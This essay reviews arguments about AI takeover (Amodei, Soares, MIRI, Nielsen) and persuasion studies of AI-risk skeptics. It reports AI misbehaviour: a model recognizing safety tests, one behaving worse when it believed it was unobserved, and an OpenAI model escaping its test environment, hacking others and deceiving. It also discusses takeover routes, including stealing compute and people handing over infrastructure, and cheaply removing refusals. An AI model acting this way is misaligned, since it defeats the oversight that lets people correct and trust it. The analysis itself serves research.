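Amodei wants companies to get better at shaping an AI's character, to learn to examine its inner workings, and to monitor models in use and publish the problems they find. He would start with transparency laws. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI companies to disclose how they handle risks and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

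Amodei distinguishes between burdens a company accepts for itself and burdens a law imposes on everyone. A credible danger is enough to justify the first. But many of the people a law would bind doubt that the danger exists, and he admits they might be right. He therefore wants stricter laws only if stronger evidence emerges, which he expects transparency to provide. He thinks there is a decent chance that much more drastic action will eventually be justified.

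Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on. But he wants to deny China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This could give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

These remedies suit his modest claim about motives better than they suit his expectations about speed. If AI may be building its own successors within two years, a legislature that first requires reports, then studies them, and then writes a stricter law could easily act too late. The evidence may also be hard to get. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another model's beliefs to make it think it wasn't being tested, it behaved worse. He hopes that looking inside models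 will solve this problem, and perhaps it will, but a government that waits for the evidence is relying on it to do so in time.

### Soares on candor

Soares (2025) wrote *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* while promoting his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky. In it, he urged people to say what they actually believe about AI, "loudly and often". He argues that listeners are good at sensing how a speaker feels about a belief, so someone who brings up extinction as if it were shameful encourages them to treat it that way. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he had asked the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a far greater worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

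Soares also thinks that a weak proposal undermines a strong warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and to include rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill instead, and the governor vetoed it. Meanwhile, politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies. Soares concluded that they had not understood what the bill was about. He found this understandable, because someone who believed that everyone was about to die would ask for more than an annual report. He writes that people notice such a mismatch and that it looks "fishy".

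A friend who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits the episode fits both views.

Amodei and Soares explain much the same political failure differently. Amodei believes that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024, in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, provoked a backlash that turned policymakers away from the risks. Soares believes that timid advocates never told policymakers what the risks were. Neither has a comparison that could show who is right. Amodei also mentions that AI stands to earn trillions of dollars a year, which would make restrictions hard to pass however people argued for them.

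Soares's best evidence is the praise his book received before publication. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Their praise is a good sign that such people will tolerate blunt language. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and cold emails to celebrities got few replies. Soares adds that some of the people who praised the book were quite skeptical at first, but he doesn't say how many.

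### A test that depends on the speaker

In the comments, Soares suggested that speakers ask themselves whether they have plainly stated the key issue and how dire they think it is. His example of cowardice was saying that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, though he counted this as cowardly only when the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. By this test, Noah Smith could recommend opening with bioterrorism in good conscience, since it is his main fear, but Liron Shapira could not follow that advice without hiding his main worry, which is superintelligence.

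A mild claim is therefore acceptable if the speaker believes it. One commenter rejected the claim in the title of Soares's book but agreed with him about courage, and suggested saying confidently that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Amodei's position is also acceptable if he means what he writes. An author can even argue from assumptions weaker than their own beliefs, as long as they state those beliefs too.

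Another commenter pointed out that people are constantly told to worry about unlikely but terrible events, and have learned to ignore such appeals. Soares agreed that falling back on "even if the chance is tiny" does a lot of damage. This is a problem for weak-assumption arguments, which usually support lower probabilities. Writers who believe the chance is only 5 percent have to say so, but those who believe it is 80 percent and say 5 because it sounds safer may be dismissed for it.

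The main objection to Soares's advice to present the danger as obvious came from a commenter, who said that listeners who disagree will wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. The commenter added that it is easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that AI might want to take their stuff, and that speakers should show they know this. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to believe something they don't. His advice was meant for people who are 90 percent confident of catastrophe but turn vague in front of outsiders because they fear seeming overconfident to colleagues who put the chance at 25 percent.

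### The years that MIRI left out

*The Problem*, posted to LessWrong in August 2025, states explicitly that MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and wants a worldwide ban on developing it.

MIRI calls its picture of a superintelligence a "minimum floor", but that minimum is high. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant human scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 192 years, which MIRI rounds to two hundred. One of Amodei's geniuses would do between ten weeks and two years of thinking in the same week. The assumption about the quality of the scientists' thinking is modest, since they need no ideas beyond human reach, but the assumed speed is extravagant. To justify that speed, MIRI notes that transistors switch millions of times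 faster than connections in the brain. But a single thought in an AI takes an enormous number of switches, so the comparison does not show how fast an AI would think.

MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow the scientists down. It expects them to work like space probe designers, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive.

The text has little about any period in which AI is roughly as good as people. It included the claim that once AI can do something at all, it almost immediately becomes far better at it than any human. Ryan Greenblatt objected that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, programming, essay writing and recognizing dogs in pictures. Someone from MIRI conceded that the claim was hyperbolic, and estimated that the change had taken about eight years in Go and forty in chess. They suggested saying instead that within "a handful of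 years" people can usually no longer compete. Mathematics fits this version well. According to Amodei, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic in about 2023, and in 2026 it produced the Navier–Stokes proof that impressed Aaronson.

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thought the correction made the argument for takeover much more complicated. If AIs about as good as humans at research and computer security exist for several years before superintelligence, everyone will know by then that AI is a huge deal. Researchers will be able to study how AIs go wrong, put them to work on safety, and use them to guard against their successors. These AIs would also be dangerous, but he thought people could probably control them. He estimated that three such years would cut the chance of takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be. He still put the overall chance at about 35 percent.

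The person from MIRI agreed that this was a bad place to exaggerate, but asked whether three years would change what anyone should do. A colleague who had worked on the text defended it more firmly, saying that it was a short introduction for people who had never heard of takeoff speeds, and that explaining the distinction only to say that both cases probably end the same way would waste their time. Shlegeris compared this approach to warning that America will be invaded on the East Coast without knowing which coast it will be. America might need a bigger army either way, Shlegeris said, but people can't assess the warning if it describes the wrong invasion. The colleague replied that, in terms of the analogy, their audience didn't know any geography.

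Shlegeris has the stronger argument here. People who have never heard the word "takeoff" can easily understand the difference between a superintelligence that appears overnight and one that appears after people have worked alongside human-level AI for three years. Many of the informed readers MIRI has failed to convince disagree with it about those years.

Yudkowsky did not think that slower progress would help much. He compared AI to a dragon raised in your city. You can learn about it only while it is small, and you have to get everything right once it is big enough to burn the city down, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow up. He later supposed that two dozen things change between AIs too weak to kill us and AIs that can. If people notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, there are still six that nobody has prepared for.

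Shlegeris answered that a lesson can carry over to new conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also saw no reason to expect AIs to start plotting at about the level of ability they would need to win. If they start much earlier, people can catch them while they are weak and try out remedies. If they start much later, AIs will for a time surpass humans without plotting, and can help. Greenblatt guessed a 60 percent chance that AIs would not plot until somewhat after they surpassed top experts, and about a 35 percent chance that this would happen and people would also succeed in handing safety research over to them. MIRI assumes that these estimates are far too high when it replies that both cases probably end the same way.

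### A policy example

How much the missing years matter for policy depends on how quickly a government reacts. Suppose a company takes two months to notice that its AIs are stealing computing power and another month to report it. If the government then takes nine months to find the machines and shut them down, the whole process takes a year.

If the thieves are human-level AIs that need three years to gather money, allies and weapons, the government stops them two years before they are ready. Better security, as Ricón wanted, would increase that margin. But if AI improves itself from human level to beyond anyone's control in six weeks, it will have won before the company notices anything.

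MIRI's most urgent request is an "off switch", meaning the chip tracking, monitored sites and chain of command that governments would need to halt advanced AI work quickly. Suppose this cuts the reporting time to a day and the government's response to a week. The whole process would then take about ten weeks, which is more than fast enough against human-level AIs but still four weeks too late against the rapid superintelligence. In the example, only stopping before anyone builds the dangerous system works against both, which is why MIRI also wants a ban.

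A reader who accepts only the human-level danger thus has good reason to support reporting laws, better security and an off switch, but much less reason to support a ban. MIRI hopes to win over some of these readers, and points out that an off switch would also be useful in smaller accidents, such as if AIs got stuck in a loop and slowed down the internet. MIRI is itself using a milder argument here, but Soares could hardly object, because MIRI plainly states its real fear in the same text.

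The example makes the weaker measures look too effective in one respect, because human-level AIs that do AI research might produce much better AIs before their three years are up. Amodei expects AI to build AI soon, which resembles the fast case, but the laws he supports are better suited to the slow one. Chip controls would help only if American companies used their lead to be careful.

### Dropping the seizure of power

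The example also assumes that the government acts once it knows. In MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), one member of the institute, speaking only for themselves, argues that the government probably wouldn't act. On this view, AI will not have to seize the power grid, the financial system or the internet, because people will hand them over. People connect the best available AI to everything it can improve, and an AI strong enough to threaten humanity will almost by definition be the best available.

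Two investment firms might have equally good AIs, but one employs a team to check every recommendation, while the other follows them blindly and can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm will make much more money. Similarly, if a hospital uses AI to save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred, a hundred more patients will die each week if it removes the AI.

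It is hard to imagine people agreeing to shut down something so useful. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honor. After an outcry over the cost and the danger, President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. People would presumably put up with more to save their own lives, but they would first have to agree that their lives were at stake.

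The example of the investment firms leaves out the risk of blind trust. One disastrous trade could bankrupt the second firm and lead its rivals to check their AIs. Still, the argument about dependence is persuasive, and it doesn't need the author's assumption of superintelligence, because the trading AI only has to be better than human traders. Such dependence would therefore also help Karnofsky's human-level AIs with one of their hardest tasks, finding somewhere that nobody will turn them off.

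It is less clear that a voluntary handover counts as a takeover. While people are happy with how AI runs the power grid, they haven't lost control against their wishes. They lose it when they want the grid back and the AI can stop them. A takeover can therefore happen without a violent seizure, but only if the AI's goals eventually conflict with what people want.

### Dropping the rogue AI

In a 2025 talk, Nielsen dropped that condition as well. He argued that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give to anyone who used it. There may be a "recipe for ruin", his term for a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. AI that speeds up science could find it, and an obedient AI could explain it to someone who wanted to use it.

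Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen fears AI would greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen does not expect those refusals to hold. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a downloadable model to give much more help with pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society has usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they appeared. He expects this approach to work well in the short term but finds it much harder to defend over the medium term.

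Amodei has the same fear, and discusses it separately from AI that acts on its own. He is more hopeful about safeguards. Anthropic runs a second system that blocks answers about biological weapons, which accounts for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He also thinks many disturbed people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, though he calls this "very flimsy protection". He admits that nothing forces other companies to pay for safeguards.

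Nielsen concludes that skeptics who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk of extinction, and that much of the work on making AI do what people intend speeds up progress toward dangerous abilities. Because he assumes superintelligence throughout, he answers only the skeptics who doubt that AI would turn on us, not those who doubt that it could ever be so capable.

One can argue that AI might take control of the future from humanity without assuming nanotechnology, self-improvement, superintelligence or even a violent seizure of power. But the argument must assume an AI that acts against human wishes, because without that premise the conclusion is no longer about AI takeover. If a cult used an obedient AI to make a virus, the result might be just as deadly, but it would not be an AI takeover. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a takeover at 4 percent and the chance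 of a catastrophe that people cause with AI's help at 6 percent. If the two do not overlap, the total is 10 percent. That total may justify a great deal of caution about AI, but only 4 points of it come from takeover.

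## Tests of which arguments move skeptics

Writers who choose between these arguments mostly guess which ones readers will accept. Ricón guessed that a case without speculative technology would reach more people, and Soares guessed that candor would. In a 2022 competition for short arguments about AI safety, one entrant submitted an early version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, in which a suddenly superintelligent AI emails laboratories to order the first components and may need only about a week. The entrant warned that technology executives, machine-learning researchers and maybe policymakers would find this very bizarre, and advised saving it for people with some experience with futurism.

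The warning came with no evidence, but it depends on two claims that researchers can test. The first is that skeptics reject AI takeover because of the speculative technology. The second is that more of them would change their minds if writers left the technology out.

### What skeptics say they doubt

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of Americans, 59 percent agreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the objections from a new sample of people who were asked for their reasons. Of those who disagreed, 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and 8.8 percent said people would keep it under control. Only 5 percent said AI was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous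 enough to do harm. Many thought other threats were more pressing.

If disbelief in AI's abilities were the main obstacle, that 5 percent should have been larger. But some of the 23.4 percent may have found the technology far-fetched without saying so. The statement also mentions no technology, such as nanobots, for them to object to.

Scott Alexander had asked more detailed questions in 2016, when he surveyed readers of his old blog. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* gives their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of how likely each step toward disaster was:

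| Step | Average rating before reading |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives before 2100 | 5.7 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 |
| A superintelligence turns hostile | 6.4 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 |

These readers doubted a fast takeoff most, which favors arguments that leave it out. Their next-largest doubt was about human-level AI itself, which Karnofsky's argument still requires. They were already fairly willing to believe that a superintelligence would win. But they were an unusual group, since 60 percent said they knew the subject at least fairly well, and a decade of progress has presumably made human-level AI easier to believe in.

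Experts have other doubts. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Only 27 percent agreed that existing methods could produce it, and 42 percent thought it too far away to be worth worrying about. Another question found that 37 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. These last two beliefs tended to go together, and people who held them also tended to think that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe.

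An argument from human-level AI does little to persuade someone who sees AI as a tool. Karnofsky and Ricón both assume that the AI wants to defeat humanity, which is what this person doubts. Field suspects that such skepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity. Only 21 percent of the experts he surveyed knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risk overstated. That correlation is weak, and the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to learn about the concept. The survey also had a response rate of only about 10 percent.

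A much longer exchange of views also failed to produce agreement. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a persuasion tournament that revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about the main threats to humanity. It followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, among the 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records on short-term questions, put it at 0.12 percent. After many hours of reading and discussion, neither group had moved far toward the other.

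Dylan Matthews argued in Vox that a lack of information could not explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much exposure to the other side would have changed more minds. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes the project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The skeptics' median estimate for severe harm over that period was 30 percent, against 40 percent for the concerned group. Severe harm included population collapse and very low well-being as well as extinction. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed more about when AI could become dangerous than about whether it could, although these figures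 don't show how many skeptics thought an AI would have to be superintelligent to take over. An argument that doesn't assume superintelligence helps with the disagreement about timing only if it persuades skeptics that the weaker AI is coming soon.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

The competition's entrant was right to expect researchers to dislike speculation. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from the authors at three leading conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. In their comments, they asked for less philosophy and more evidence, and for work that was "realistic" and not "speculative".

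The ratings support the strategy less than the comments do. Five of the readings are not meant to show that AI could defeat humanity. The overall favorite, by Jacob Steinhardt, is about how AI systems behave in new ways as they get larger. Gates's talk reports interviews with researchers, Sam Bowman urges language researchers to engage with safety, John Schulman answers common questions about alignment, and Paul Christiano surveys the field's research.

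The other three argue for the danger more directly. Stuart Russell and Ajeya Cotra both imagine AI far more capable than the people in charge of it. Joe Carlsmith assumes less. His AIs can plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They need not be superintelligent at everything or have nanotechnology. Carlsmith came last overall, and Russell was in the middle.

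This result is only weak evidence against the idea that modest assumptions win researchers over. Everyone took the readings in the same order and knew who had written them. The favorites were more technical and tended to be by machine-learning researchers. One commenter noticed that the least popular readings were also the most direct about existential risk. The differences at the top were also small. Steinhardt's average rating was 5.7 out of 7 and Gates's was 5.4, a gap that chance could easily produce. Most importantly, the ratings measured how much the researchers liked the readings, not whether the readings changed their minds.

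Conversation may have more effect. Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks, and according to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*, 51 percent reported five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That figure includes any lasting effect, and people are not very good at judging what changed their minds.

Field later ran a more informative kind of test, randomly assigning experts to read one of four texts and asking them the same questions before and after. The texts were the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about several technologies, including nanotechnology; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very rapid AI progress in the near future; and a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. The experts found Russell the most convincing, but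 their beliefs shifted only slightly toward concern, and Field could not show that any text had an effect.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a difference in final answers would usually be detectable only if it were about a full point on Field's five-point scale, and few essays change an expert's answer that much. The texts also differed in author, age, tone and subject, so even if one had clearly persuaded readers more than the others, the result would not have shown which assumption mattered.

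### Experiments with essays and short arguments

Alexander's experiment was much larger. He gave thousands of readers one of five essays, according to the last digit of their birth date, and removed the authors' names. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on the ten-point scale. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

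The four AI essays differed from the placebo but not significantly from each other. None was a weakened version of another, and three had "superintelligence" or Bostrom's name in the title. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the standard case can persuade some people, at least among blog readers who like the blog's author. One reader suspected that politeness explained part of the effect. Alexander had tried to limit this by asking only half the sample for their views beforehand, so the other half had no earlier answer to raise.

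A newer comparison is a reason for caution about all such results. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young listed the main arguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and tested them on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the rest did not change it.

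Three arguments raised estimates the most: that AI might empower people whose values others would find catastrophic, that it might speed up the invention of dangerous technologies, and that events might move too fast for humans to control. The next most effective arguments described AI as a new species, a competent agent with bad goals, or a better decision-maker than people. The top three therefore assume the least about the AI's motives. However, one of them still involves speculative technology, and the first two describe harm that people do with AI rather than AI takeover.

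The ranking is fragile because each of the eleven arguments had only about 45 of the 500 readers. If 20 percent of an argument's readers raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, that would be about nine people against seven. The eleventh argument was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, although it was also among the worst at raising estimates.

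In the first round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. A writer arguing from weak assumptions who concedes every objection may therefore gain readers' respect but leave them less convinced.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, and a LessWrong commenter was surprised that it also did worst in AI Impacts' poll of LessWrong readers. The argument mentions that experts put the chance of disaster at, for example, 5 percent. The public's estimates before reading averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11, and another commenter guessed that the 5 percent figure had lowered them. If so, giving a lower bound can backfire, because someone who already says 11 percent may hear "at least 5 percent" as "about 5 percent".

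### Messages tested in 2025 and 2026

For the largest recent test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and, in each set, picked the ones most and least likely to get them to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction fell in between, which mildly supports Noah Smith's advice to open with bioterrorism.

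This method only ranks messages against each other. A message can lose every comparison and still persuade people, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. They also compared the messages about existential risk only with messages on different subjects, not with ones about a more modest version of the same danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations, which have opposite implications for the strategy. One is that people struggle with dangers unlike anything in their experience, such as swarms of nanomachines taking them apart. Leaving out the nanomachines should then help. Another is that people avoid reminders of death. A human-level AI that kills everyone is as strong a reminder as a superintelligence that does, so weaker assumptions would not help. The researchers borrowed both explanations from other fields and acknowledge that they have no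 direct evidence about AI.

Real events may persuade skeptics better than either kind of hypothetical. The opinion research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

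The AI in that story was not superintelligent, so the result is encouraging for writers who want to argue from modest abilities. It also fits the cases of Aaronson and Smith, who changed their minds because of what AI had done. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. It did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its memo gives no sample size. The story was also true, an advantage that a hypothetical takeover lacks even if it doesn't assume superintelligence.

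The strong case can also persuade, at least with a friendly audience. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

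The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of the roughly 180 are missing from the comparison. There was no control group, and Kestin and Soares admit that some people may have felt pressure to give the speaker's answer. The result is some evidence that the blunt version doesn't drive newcomers away. It is little help in predicting how skeptics would react, since the typical attendee arrived thinking that disaster was about as likely as not. Wilson reports a similar reaction to a gentler text on superintelligence. In a pilot study, 52 percent of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe after reading a three-minute article.

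A set of British experiments on whether people expect smarter machines to be more moral comes closest to isolating the effect of capability. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) randomly assigned people to read that AI was highly intelligent or that it was not, then asked how dangerous it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. In one pilot with 331 people, half read that experts expected AI to surpass the most intelligent human, and half read that AI could never become smart in the way people are. The first group rated the danger at 5.08 on average, and the second at 4.05.

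In another pilot, the intelligent AI had found a promising vaccine, and people rated it slightly less dangerous than the unintelligent one (4.07 against 4.39), though the evidence for a difference was weak. In a later study, the ratings were almost identical. But in two further pilots, people first rated an ordinary AI and then read that it was rapidly becoming superintelligent, and their danger ratings rose by 0.83 and 0.89 points.

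Greater intelligence therefore makes AI seem more dangerous in some stories and not in others. Where it does, the weak-assumption strategy has a drawback, because an AI that readers find easier to believe in may also frighten them less. But Myers and Everett did not test arguments for takeover, and their unintelligent AI was well below human level, whereas Karnofsky's and Ricón's arguments need an AI at least as capable as a skilled person.

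Even a successful argument may not produce the concern its author wants. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not. Participants in the focus groups supported all six proposed policies, including testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of those policies may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could take over.

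### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the AI's assumed abilities while keeping the rest of a takeover argument the same. The strategy's central prediction is therefore untested, but a single experiment could test it.

The researchers would write four versions of one essay. In each, AI with the same hostile goal overcomes the same obstacles and wins, and the style, length and policy requests stay the same. The weak version has a large population of human-level AIs using roughly existing technology. The strong version has a superintelligence that invents molecular nanotechnology. Those two differ in both intelligence and technology, so to tell which difference mattered, the experiment also needs a superintelligence with existing technology, like Roko's, and human-level AIs that develop nanotechnology, like the billion AIs Epoch AI describes. No version should include a probability,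 because readers might move their own estimates toward it. A fifth group should read something unrelated for comparison.

At least a week beforehand, the researchers would ask participants how likely they think a takeover is and what they doubt most, such as AI's abilities, its motives or the timing. They would then randomly assign them to the versions. If Ricón is right, the weak version should do best among people who mainly doubt AI's abilities and have no special advantage among those who think of AI as a tool.

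After the reading, participants would separately estimate the chance of human-level AI, the chance of a takeover at that stage and the total risk. They would also say how much they trust the author, and whether they support reporting laws, better security, an off switch and a ban on superintelligence. Half would then read a skeptic's reply, since counterarguments made the arguments much less persuasive in the AI Impacts poll, and everyone would answer again a month later.

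Testing the effect on trust would take another comparison, between three groups of readers of the weak version. One group would learn in the essay itself that the author privately expects superintelligence and puts the risk much higher, another would learn this only afterwards, and the third would not learn it at all. If Soares is right about candor, those who find out afterwards should trust the author least.

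The experiment would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the usual rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

Alexander's essays raised concern by half a point on a ten-point scale, so two versions of one essay might plausibly differ by a quarter of a point. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting that difference takes 16 × (2.5/0.25)², or 1,600, people in each group. Comparing both human-level versions with both superintelligent ones would take about 800 readers per version, because each group would combine two versions. Field had 22 readers per text, and AI Impacts had about 45 per argument.

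The researchers should also decide in advance how to judge which version works better. Suppose the weak version moves 30 percent of skeptics by 5 percentage points each, and the strong version moves 10 percent of them by 20 points each. The strong version has the larger average effect, 2 points against 1.5, but the weak version moves three times as many people. Ricón wanted to reach more people, so by his standard the weak version would be better.
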